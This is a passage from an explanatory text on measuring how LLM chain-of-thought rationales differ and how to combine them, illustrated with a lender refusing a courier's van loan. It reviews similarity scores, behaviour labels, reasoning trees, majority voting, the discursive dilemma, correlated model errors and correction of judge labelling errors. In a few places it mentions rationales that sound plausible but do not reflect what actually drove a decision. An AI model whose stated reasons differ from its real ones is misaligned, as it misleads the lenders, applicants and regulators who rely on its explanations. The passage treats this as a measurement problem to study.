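Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, examined how much this number misses. They put the same questions to six models in seven languages and compared each model's response in one language with its response in another. Their figures therefore describe differences between languages, not between models, but the method would work the same way for two models. They kept only pairs with two correct answers, and gave each pair three scores:

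- **Whole-text similarity** is the cosine for the two complete responses. Averages ranged from 0.770 to 0.857.
- **Step similarity** finds the best match for each step in the other response. Averages ranged from 0.502 to 0.629.
- **Order** measures whether matching steps come in the same sequence, from −1 for reversed to 1 for identical. Averages ranged from 0.307 to 0.470.

The drop from one score to the next proves little because the scores use different scales, and the first two also rely on different embedding models. The way the scores rank pairs is better evidence. Of the quarter of pairs with the highest whole-text similarity, between 52.1% and 67.3% were outside the top quarter for step similarity, compared with the 75% expected if the two scores were unrelated. Bilingual readers' judgments of whether responses gave equivalent reasoning tended to match step similarity. Whole-text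 similarity probably does worse because two texts about the same problem share most of their subject matter, whatever they argue.

Step similarity combines two averages:

S = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the average best match for the steps of the first text, and R is the same for the second. Suppose that Model A's rationale has two steps, one about trading history and one about affordability, and that their best matches in Model B's text score 0.8 and 0.6. P is then 0.7. Model B's three paragraphs, on affordability, the card payment and the accounts, might score 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8, so R is 0.5 and

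S = 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58

The dropped remark about the card payment lowers the score, although according to Model B's output it played no part. The two models reach opposite conclusions about whether the loan is affordable, yet their affordability steps raise the score.

A score of 0.58 also means little without a baseline. In every setting Sun and colleagues tested, English responses to two wordings of the same question agreed more closely than responses in different languages. A comparison between models needs a similar baseline, such as the scores between repeated runs of each model. If two runs of Model B typically score 0.60, a score of 0.58 between the models is no evidence that they reason differently.

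Their parsing task was also easier than most because they prompted the models to number their steps. Few chains of thought in ordinary use are so clearly divided.

### Fixed lists of behaviours

Other researchers look for types of behaviour, such as planning or correcting a mistake, instead of matching sentences. They choose the behaviours in advance, and a judge reads each chain of thought and marks each behaviour yes or no, which makes the results easy to count.

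Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used nine such behaviours. GPT-4o labelled 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, some of which could also read images. The researchers then calculated how much more often answers were correct when a behaviour was present:

Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent)

The table shows the share of responses with each behaviour, as a range across question sets, and the lift for the text-only models in percentage points.

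| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary chat models | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an earlier step | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 |
| Expressing doubt | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 |
| Confidence that fits the strength of the reasoning | Roughly the same as chat models | Roughly the same as reasoning models | +79.6 |

Reasoning models show far more behaviour that looks careful, but two of their three characteristic behaviours, hesitating and exploring alternatives, are little or no evidence that the answer is correct. Ranking models by how often they do either is therefore not a ranking by reliability.

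The figure of 79.6 points is somewhat doubtful because GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled the responses, and a judge who knows that an answer is wrong may be quicker to call the model overconfident. Expressed doubt is easier to identify from the text than overconfidence, and GPT-4o agreed fairly well with three other judges on that label, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.79.

Question difficulty also complicates comparisons, because hard questions can produce both more self-correction and more wrong answers. To account for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer 250 mathematics problems eight times each and compared attempts at the same problem. With thinking mode on, attempts that contained a self-correction were correct 27 percentage points more often than those without one. For expressions of doubt, the difference was about one point. At least for this model, self-correction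 is therefore a better sign of a correct answer than the overall lift suggests.

The comparison was possible only because the same behaviour appeared in some attempts at a problem and not in others. One response from each of two models is therefore weak evidence that one of them "corrects itself more".

In the loan example, the list would record that Model B expressed doubt and considered a further fact, while Model A did neither. It would not record what the doubt was about. A third model that refused the courier without hesitation, solely because of the missed card payment, could have exactly the same labels as Model A.

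### Lists drawn from the texts themselves

A fixed list can also miss habits its designers didn't anticipate. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with LOT (LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), a method that builds its list from the texts. The input is a set of questions, each with one chain of thought from each of two models.

1. Llama 3.3, the language model that does the labelling, reads both texts for one question and describes features that distinguish them. The two models have codenames, so that it can't rely on what it knows about them.
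2. It looks for these features in other texts. One version of LOT records only whether a feature is present, and another labels every sentence and counts.
3. A statistical classifier learns to predict from the features which model wrote a text.
4. When the classifier gets a pair wrong, Llama 3.3 compares that pair and adds new features. The process normally ends when the list has stayed the same for 20 rounds.

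The output is a list of features in plain English, plus the classifier. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 80–100% for models that differ substantially in size, origin or speciality, compared with 50% for guessing. The list of features isn't arbitrary, since five separate runs on one pair of models produced largely the same themes, with an average accuracy of 97.2%.

Closely related models are harder to tell apart. The table shows results from the counting version for AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which its developers trained from the DeepSeek model in the second row.

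| AceReason compared with | Graduate science | Competition maths (AIME) | Other maths (MATH-500) | Code (CRUXEVAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% | 67% | 79% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90% | 80% | 65% | 89% |
| Magistral-Small | 88% | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 100% | 80% | 92% | 99% |

The AIME column is based on only 15 test questions, so one or two texts can change a result by several points. On the hardest questions, recording only whether features were present often worked little better than guessing. For AceReason and Phi-4 on AIME, it gave 60%, compared with 80% for counting them. The models seem to use many of the same strategies there, but not equally often.

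Phi-4 repeatedly checks that its answer has the required format. Seed-Coder, a model trained to reason about code, wrote Python functions for 20% of the problems in one mathematics set, while Qwen3-8B never did so unprompted. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B are both right about 98% of the time on one set of coding questions, but Qwen3-14B tends to work through example inputs, while QwQ-32B spends more time on what each input contributes.

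None of this shows whether two models gave the same reasons. A handwriting expert can tell who wrote a letter without following its argument, and LOT's classifier can succeed in a similar way. Its formula makes this clear:

P(model A wrote the text) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Each x records one feature, and each w is the weight the classifier has learned for it. A reason that both models give equally often doesn't help tell them apart. Llama 3.3 is instructed to propose only features that separate the two texts, so such a reason would normally not reach the list, but these shared reasons are exactly the ones the lender needs to know about.

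A classifier can therefore be highly accurate even when the models' reasons are identical. For example, if Model B always writes "Wait" and Model A never does, the classifier can identify them perfectly even when they agree about every applicant. Accuracy can also be low when the models give different reasons in a similar style. Chen and colleagues also warn that LOT may leave out real differences, because it stops once it has enough features to tell the models apart.

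Some of the features affect performance. Chen and colleagues had small Qwen3 models summarise their own reasoning, add or remove types of step to make it more like the largest Qwen3 model's, and expand the result into a new chain of thought. Accuracy on the graduate science questions rose by 3.3–5.7% for three of the four models.

*Assertion and Belief* (2026) shows that researchers can build a list of reasons in the same bottom-up way. It examines how models judge sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", which are odd to say although they could be true. The researchers listed the moves that models made in 1,741 chains of thought. The models mostly either applied a known rule about assertion, which marks the sentence as odd, or reinterpreted the sentence to make it acceptable. Several differently worded moves served the same purpose, much like the two descriptions of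 the courier's short history.

This comes much closer to what the lender wants. It works partly because every text in the study judges the same kind of sentence, which narrows the range of possible reasons. An inventory of reasons for van loans would not help with mortgages or repairs, and someone would still have to decide which reasoning steps count as the same reason.

### Chains of thought as trees

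Lists of features ignore how the parts of an argument fit together. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, keep some of this information with LCoT2Tree, a tool that converts a long chain of thought into a tree. DeepSeek-V3 does the reading:

1. It writes a short outline of the main steps.
2. The tool splits the original text at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify".
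3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each piece to one or more steps in the outline.
4. It labels each piece as continuing the previous one, exploring an alternative, backtracking or verifying.
5. The tool assembles the tree. A piece that moves on to a later step extends the current branch, and a piece that returns to an earlier step starts a new one.

A second program, a neural network that takes graphs as input, can then compare the trees. On competition mathematics, it distinguished DeepSeek-R1 from a smaller model trained on R1's output with 67.88% accuracy, and that smaller model from Grok-3-mini-beta with 93.22% accuracy. Using only text length gave 55.17% and 61.06%, respectively, so the structure of the reasoning carries information that length does not.

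Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a tree's shape isn't enough to tell whether an answer is correct. They found well-formed trees that led to wrong answers because the model had misread the question or miscalculated. They also found poorly formed trees with correct answers, some of which the model had guessed. Another language model produces the outline and the labels, and its mistakes become part of the tree.

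In the loan example, Model A uses none of the transition phrases, so its text stays in one piece even though it contains two or three considerations. The only such phrase in Model B's text is "Wait", so the card payment and the missing accounts end up in the same piece. Better splitting would fix that, but not the deeper problem that a tree's shape doesn't depend on what the reasoning is about. If Model B had stopped to consider the courier's surname instead of her card payment, the tree could look the same.

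### How far people agree on the labels

All these methods use software to read the texts, and people may not agree on the right reading either. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, had two people label the style of 68 texts, half from a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B and half from its ordinary chat version. They could choose "formal", "everyday", "mixed" or "undetermined". Cohen's kappa was low for both versions:

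| Version of the model | One overall label | Label rebuilt from yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.15 | 0.19 |

One text concerns whether "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle" implies "You ought to recycle the plastic bottle or incinerate it at home". The chat version cites the logical rule that P implies "P or Q", but then rejects the conclusion because nothing in the first sentence supports incineration. One annotator labelled this text "everyday" and the other "mixed", and neither label is clearly wrong.

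The annotators had also answered three narrower questions about each text: whether it explicitly used logical language, everyday interpretation or expressions of uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues computed a new overall label from these answers, and the last column is based on this label. They conclude that the annotators often saw the same signals in the reasoning version's texts but combined them differently. In the chat version's texts, even the individual signals were ambiguous. With only 34 texts per version, the exact values are uncertain.

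Nyandwi and colleagues got much better agreement with yes-or-no questions. In a manual check of 120 texts, people agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 labels, for a kappa of 0.902. The two studies covered different behaviours and texts, so they don't measure the same difficulty. But together they suggest that a lender would do better to ask "Does the text mention the length of the trading history?" than "Is this refusal mainly about stability?" The answer to the narrower question still wouldn't show how much weight the model gave to the trading history.

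### Preference votes

It is easier to show people two rationales for the same question and ask which they prefer. Many such votes produce a ranking, often through Elo ratings like those used in chess. This method needs neither steps nor labels, but the result is hard to interpret.

In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what voters prefer in a rationale. They took 1,367 questions involving mathematics or logic from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' responses, and 80 from a test, MT Bench. They scored the rationales on 12 attributes, trained a model to predict the votes from these scores, and measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

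Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors, but their order depended on who scored the rationales. For Chatbot Arena, the best predictor was plausibility when GPT-4o did the scoring, correctness when Gemini did, and completeness when human annotators did. Going by Gemini's scores, voters also seemed to dislike concise rationales on Chatbot Arena but like them on MT Bench. The human annotators were three of the paper's authors, who did not measure how closely they agreed.

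A reader may therefore vote for a rationale because they found it correct, convincing or thorough, and we can't tell which from the vote. If they chose it because it was convincing, the vote measures plausibility, and an unfaithful rationale can be very plausible. Li and colleagues recommend rating each attribute separately. On MT Bench, separate ratings placed GPT-3.5-Turbo above GPT-4 for arithmetic accuracy and for avoiding contradictions, which a single ranking would have hidden.

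Separate ratings measure how good each rationale is, not whether the rationales give the same reasons. Readers might prefer Model B's refusal because it shows the sums, or Model A's because it is short. The courier could not learn from either result whether to pay off her car loan or wait for another year's accounts.

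## Combining many rationales into one finding

A lender that runs each application through several models still has to send the applicant one letter and give its regulator one set of figures. To write the letter, it has to merge the models' rationales into one account, which is hard because they can contradict each other. To produce the figures, it has to count, for example, how many of last year's 10,000 refusals cited a short trading history. That count is hard to get right because whoever labels the rationales makes mistakes, and may make more of them with one model than with another.

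### What a majority vote throws away

The best-known way to combine chains of thought is self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). A model answers the same question many times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies, and the most common answer wins. If run i produces the reasoning zᵢ and the answer yᵢ, the chosen answer is

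ŷ = the y that maximises Σ 1[yᵢ = y]

where 1[yᵢ = y] is 1 if run i ended in answer y and 0 otherwise.

The method can improve accuracy a lot. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 40 runs raised the score of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school math problems. The correct answer can win the vote even when most runs are wrong. If 30% of runs give the correct answer and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 7% of the votes.

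But the formula doesn't include the reasoning zᵢ. The software takes the answer from the end of each text and ignores the rest. In statistical terms, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says the method "marginalizes out the reasoning paths".

Suppose we run Model B nine times on the courier's application for a van loan. It refuses seven times, four because of her short trading history and three because of the missed card payment. The 7–2 vote for refusal doesn't help the courier decide what to change. An obvious fix is to take a majority vote on the reasons as well.

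### Three models and one loan

Suppose the lender approves a loan only if the applicant has both an adequate income and an adequate credit history. It asks three models about another applicant:

| | Adequate income? | Adequate credit history? | Approve the loan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

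The majority answers are inconsistent even though each model's own answers are consistent. If the lender decides every column by majority vote, it will send the applicant a letter saying that she met both conditions but can't have the loan.

A majority can accept each premise of an argument while a majority rejects the conclusion. This is called the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, trace it to legal scholars who noticed it in courts with several judges. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract. Two out of three judges may accept each of these premises, while only one accepts both and finds the defendant liable. The conflict can be starker with more premises. In another of their examples, three workers vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device,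 and all three vote against it even though a majority accepts each of the three premises in favour.

For the legal scholars, the lesson was that a court must choose between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. List and Pettit draw a more general one, that majority voting can turn consistent individual judgments into an inconsistent collective set. (Mongin (2012) also insists that these are two distinct problems.) They prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. No method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective judgments, including everything that follows from them, if it meets three conditions:

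- It accepts any combination of individual judgments, provided that each participant's own set is complete and consistent.
- It gives every participant the same weight.
- It treats every proposition alike, and decides each one only from the votes on that proposition.

The lender therefore can't settle both conditions and the decision by majority vote without contradiction. It could have the models vote only on income and credit history and derive the decision from the results, but it would then approve the loan although two of the three models refused it. It could let one model decide and use that model's reasons. Or it could accept only findings with very broad support. List and Pettit report that contradictions can't arise if, for k propositions, each finding needs more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. With three propositions, a finding needs more than two thirds of the votes, which here means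 all three models. The models aren't unanimous on any of the three propositions, so the lender would have no findings.

The dilemma also disappears if the models differ only in how strict they are. For example, a lenient model might accept both the income and the history, a stricter one only the income, and the strictest neither. The majority answer then matches the middle model's on every question. In the table, Models 2 and 3 are strict about different things, so there is no such middle model.

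Voting on the conditions first is probably the best choice for a lender with a written rule, because the reasons in the letter then support the decision. But List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which propositions should count as premises. Free-text rationales can also leave out a condition. A model that refuses a loan over the credit history may never mention the income, and the lender can't count that omission as a yes.

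### Merging the steps themselves

Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, combine the reasoning as well as the answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Four small open-weight models from different developers each answer the question three times, without seeing each other's work. This gives 12 texts.
2. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, extracts the steps from each text. It labels each one as planning, fact, reasoning or conclusion, and links it to its premises, the earlier steps that support it.
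3. An embedding model groups steps of the same type with similar meanings. The average cosine similarity within a group must be at least 0.55. Qwen3.8-27B then checks whether the steps in each group make the same claim, and splits the group if they don't.
4. A formula gives each group a weight based on how many texts contain the step and how well supported its premises are.
5. The answer with the highest weight wins. The system returns the best-supported line of reasoning for that answer and for each competing answer.

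The share of texts that contain step c is its attestation, α(c). If one text repeats a step three times, it still counts once. The weight of a fact is simply its attestation. For any other step,

W(c) = α(c) × max φ(h)

where h is a set of premises that some text gives for the step, and φ(h) is the average weight of the premises in that set. If different texts support the step in different ways, only the strongest set counts.

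In the paper's example, 8 of the 12 texts contain a step, and it has two sets of premises, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.3:

W(c) = 8/12 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

For the courier, the step might be "her average income is not a reliable guide". The stronger set might consist of the 14 months of trading, which appears in 9 of the 12 texts, and a seasonal dip in deliveries, which appears in 3. The average of 9/12 and 3/12 is 0.5.

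Averaging the premises is generous, because the well-attested fact offsets the one that only three texts mention, even if the step needs both. Using the weaker premise alone would give 8/12 × 0.25 ≈ 0.17. In either case, the weight isn't a probability that the step is true.

The formula can also be applied to the loan in the table. Assume that all three models state the same basic facts, and that each refusal depends only on the condition that the model considers unmet. Attestation enters twice, once for the concluding step and once for the answer itself:

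refuse: 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 ≈ 0.15

approve: 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.07

The system would refuse the loan and cite either the income or the credit history, although only one of the three models objected to each. The full graph would show that a majority considered each factor adequate, which a count of the answers would not. But the lender would still have to choose between the majority against the loan and the majorities that found the income and the credit history adequate.

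### What the merged graph adds

Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on 1,619 questions from seven sets covering tax law, science, medicine, stories and logic. They compared it with majority voting on the same 12 texts and with two debate methods, in which models read each other's answers before answering again.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 69.0% | 15,800 |
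| Reasoning Consensus | 69.4% | 65,100 |
| ReConcile (debate) | 69.5% | 33,600 |
| Mixture-of-Agents (debate) | 70.3% | 31,600 |

Accuracy is a poor reason to adopt Reasoning Consensus. Over three runs of the whole test, it corrected 110 of voting's wrong answers but got 91 wrong that voting had right, and it used 4.1 times as many tokens as voting, about half of them to extract the steps. Most of the benefit came from tied votes, which were about 5% of cases. In those cases it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers.

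The method did worse when a correct answer could be justified in many ways. On the logic problems, it got 13 answers wrong that voting had got right, and in nine of these the correct answer was "uncertain". The researchers suggest that uncertainty can be justified in different ways, so the steps in those rationales merge less often. A lender might see the same effect with an applicant who has several unrelated weaknesses. If each model's rationale gives a different reason for refusing her, each reason gets a low weight, even though the case for refusal may be strong.

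The graph is more useful for finding where the models disagree. In one tax question, the texts split six to six. Both sides started from the same facts, but the reasoning for the wrong answer included a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that appeared in only two texts. A reader could check that calculation without reading all 12 texts. In another question, about whether Alice counted as a relative of Bob for tax purposes, eight texts gave the wrong answer because they treated Alice, not Bob, as the taxpayer. Reasoning Consensus also produced the wrong answer, but its graph kept the correct reasoning of the other four.

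Eighteen graduate students tried the graphs in a user study. Each saw two questions with graphs, two with a debate transcript, and two with all 12 texts and a vote count. They had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and where the two sides diverged. They were right 82% of the time with graphs, 82% with vote counts and 79% with debates. They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with graphs, 5.1 with vote counts and 4.4 with debates, and 14 of the 18 preferred graphs for future use.

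The time saving is plausible but uncertain with so few people. The difference in time between graphs and vote counts narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), although the students' lower effort ratings were significant. The majority answer was wrong in half of the questions, but none of the comprehension questions were about whether it was right, so the study doesn't show whether graphs help people catch mistakes. It also doesn't show whether the steps in the graph caused the models' answers, which would require tests like resampling.

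### Errors in extraction and merging

The vote count depends on 12 answers that are easy to read off, while the graph depends on hundreds of judgments by software about what a text means. Parulekar and colleagues report that 95.3% of the extracted graphs were valid, but the detailed checks behind this figure concern form, for example whether each graph has exactly one conclusion and no circular support. When the 18 students compared 30 extracted steps with the source texts, three students per step, they judged the step fully grounded 64% of the time, partly grounded 32% of the time and unsupported 3% of the time. An auditor who wants to quote a reason would therefore have to go back to the original text.

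The students also checked whether pairs of steps made the same claim. They agreed with 83% of the merges and 98% of the decisions to keep steps apart. The wrong merges may not distort large groups much. In a group of eight steps, one step that doesn't belong makes 7 of the 28 pairs wrong, or 25%, so an error rate of 17% would fit a group where "8 of 12" should often be "7 of 12". But in a group of two, one wrong merge makes a step that only one model wrote look like a point of agreement.

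Some matching steps also stay unmerged. The grouping stage ruled out 83.1% of all pairs, and the model that checks merges would have accepted 1.7% of those, or 1.4% of all pairs. The stage kept only 16.9% of pairs, so even if every one was a true match, it missed about one match in 13.

The result also depends on which model extracts the steps and checks the merges. In the run that tested this, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.3% when Qwen3-8B did both, slightly below the 68.9% for voting. Without any check on the merges, accuracy fell to 67.5% because the embedding model grouped steps with similar wording but different content, such as the same calculation with different numbers. The problems of dividing a text into steps and matching them, described above for pairs of models, therefore also affect the combined finding.

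### When agreement is weak evidence

Even perfect merging would measure only how many texts contain a step, which Parulekar and colleagues call "corroboration, not verification". In one of their medical examples, six texts misidentified a birth defect as an omphalocele, and this high count made the wrong step look reliable. The conclusion correctly identified the defect as gastroschisis.

Agreement between models is strong evidence when they make their mistakes independently, but they often don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figure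 was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to make the same errors. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A lender that buys models from two suppliers therefore can't be sure that their judgments are independent.

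Shared errors limit the value of adding more models. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for the effective number of voters when N voters have an average correlation of ρ:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation (ρ) of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The ten judges therefore provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (N_eff = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5). With the same correlation, a thousand judges would provide less information than five independent ones, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

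In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, while the best single model reached 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

Overlapping training data is a likely cause of shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping data among the causes, along with similar training methods and architectures. Those correlations probably overstate the shared mistakes, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors,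 even though neither could have done better by knowing what the other knew.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the mathematics of correlated votes to conclude that software should examine the reasoning instead of just counting answers. This can help when a shared mistake is visible, like the wrong calculation in the tax question. But counting reasoning steps has the same problem as counting answers, because models can also share reasons. If lending manuals in the training data contain warnings about short trading histories, twelve texts may all repeat them. Their agreement is then evidence of what the manuals contain and much weaker evidence that this courier is a bad risk.

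Parulekar and colleagues found that correct texts from different models shared 28.5% of their steps, compared with 36.9% for correct texts from the same model. This is some evidence of diversity between models, and it supports using several of them. But two texts from the same model already differ in almost two thirds of their steps, so most of the variety between models may be ordinary variation between runs or steps that the software failed to match. The danger is that models share mistakes, and these figures don't measure that because they cover only correct texts.

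Merging rationales from several models can't establish why one of them made a decision. If Model B refused the courier and the lender later asks three other models to explain the refusal, the merged account describes how four models would argue the case. This can help a reviewer judge whether the refusal was reasonable. However, if something influenced all four models and none of them mentions it, it won't appear in the graph.

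### Correcting a count for labelling errors

The lender can produce the regulator's figures without merging the rationales. It picks a reason, such as a short trading history, and has a judge mark whether each refusal states it. The raw count will be wrong because the judge misses the reason in some refusals and marks it as present in others that don't state it.

Two rates describe these errors. Sensitivity is the true positive rate (the share of texts with the reason that the judge marks), and specificity is the true negative rate (the share of texts without it that the judge leaves unmarked). The share that the judge marks is then

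observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge marks the reason in 20% of refusals by each of two models, with a specificity of 0.95 for both. One model states the reason plainly, and the judge finds it 90% of the time. The other places it deep in long texts, and the judge finds it only half the time.

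Plain model: (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 18%

Wordy model: (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33%

The raw figures are identical, but the wordy model's rationales include the reason almost twice as often as the plain model's. The correction lowers the plain model's figure because it has more false alarms than missed statements, and raises the wordy model's figure because it has more missed statements than false alarms.

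*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to language-model judges. People estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity by labelling a sample of texts that the judge has also labelled, called a calibration set. The reason can be more common in this sample than in the full set, so the lender can look for extra examples of a rare reason. But the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets.

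The calibration set adds uncertainty of its own. Let p be the observed rate, θ the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. If the judge labels n texts, and people label m₁ texts with the reason and m₀ without it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Suppose the lender has 10,000 refusals from each model, and people label 100 texts of each kind per model. The 95% margins are then about 4 percentage points around the 18% and 10 points around the 33%. If the lender knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margins would be about 1 and 2 points. The lender would therefore need more human labels to narrow the margins much, because more refusals would barely help.

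Lee and colleagues tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes used for calibration. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95–99% of the time. However, none of the seven judges they compared on this data was accurate enough to improve on estimating the rate from the human labels alone. On an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Before a lender pays for 10,000 judge labels, it should check whether a few hundred labels by its own staff would give a narrower margin of error.

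### One correction for two models

The judge needs to be calibrated separately for each model, because a shared calibration can hide differences between models. If the lender used an average sensitivity of 0.7 for both models in the example, both estimates would be 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 23%, and the difference between them would disappear.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same calibration for both models can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler compared how accurately Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions. One of the judges, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

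| How the difference was estimated | Gemma's lead in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it using the judge's labels on the remaining texts. It was the only method here that identified the right leader, but it overstated the lead. The shared correction was less accurate than no correction because its formula divides by the same sum minus 1, which magnifies any mismatch when the judge is poor. In mathematics, where the models were nearly tied and the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between them, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points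 behind. Fiedler recommends that researchers report the judge's error rates separately for each model and make weaker claims when the judge is poor or the rates differ.

These studies concern correct answers and preferred responses. The closest application to reasons is in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made similar points. Among pairs labelled by people, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968). The study then corrected the rates for 65,704 pairs. The calibration set had no pairs of comments by two human reviewers, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates also applied to those pairs, which it acknowledges is untested.

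### Rare reasons and silent judges

As with METR's detector, when a reason is rare, most of the refusals a judge marks as stating it can be false alarms. If 1% of refusals state the reason, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 will mark about 5.9% of all refusals. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern for content that breaks a platform's rules. It also warns that error rates can vary from item to item. If the judge makes more mistakes on complicated applications, a calibration set of simple ones will give the wrong correction.

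The formula can return impossible values. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 marks the reason as present in 3% of refusals, the corrected rate is −0.02 / 0.85, or about −2%. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes, this happens whenever the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate. A negative result may mean that the reason is very rare, or that the specificity measured on the calibration set does not apply to these texts.

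A count of zero can mislead in a different way. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that screened AI agents handling transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns and in one test reported no defects. With perfect specificity, the formula leaves a count of zero unchanged, however low the sensitivity. But a judge that doesn't recognise a kind of defect will miss it every time, whereas one that missed defects at random would catch some in a large sample. Similarly, a judge that looks for "discrimination" may never mark a text that rejects applicants for "poor cultural fit".

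Adding more judges helps only partly, because judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored these shared errors.

### How often a reason was stated, and how often it was used

The people who label the calibration set read each text and decide whether it says the trading history was too short. The corrected figure of 33% therefore estimates how often the wordy model states this reason. The labels contain no information about how often the trading history led to a refusal, so the figure doesn't estimate that.

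In principle, the same algebra could take the lender one step further. Let r be the chance that the model states the reason when it affected the decision, and s the chance that the model states it when it didn't. Then

used = (stated − s) / (r − s)

The rate r is like the acknowledgement rate in the cue tests, but for a reason that nobody planted. The rate s covers cases like the housing model's remark about the wiring, where the model gave a respectable reason that made no difference. Both rates are hard to measure, and the result is very sensitive to them. Suppose r is 0.5 and the model states the reason in 33% of refusals. The trading history then affected about 58% of the refusals if s is 0.1, but only about 15% if s is 0.3. To find out which is closer, the lender would have to change the trading history in a sample of applications, run them again and see which decisions change.

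## Structured records in place of free text

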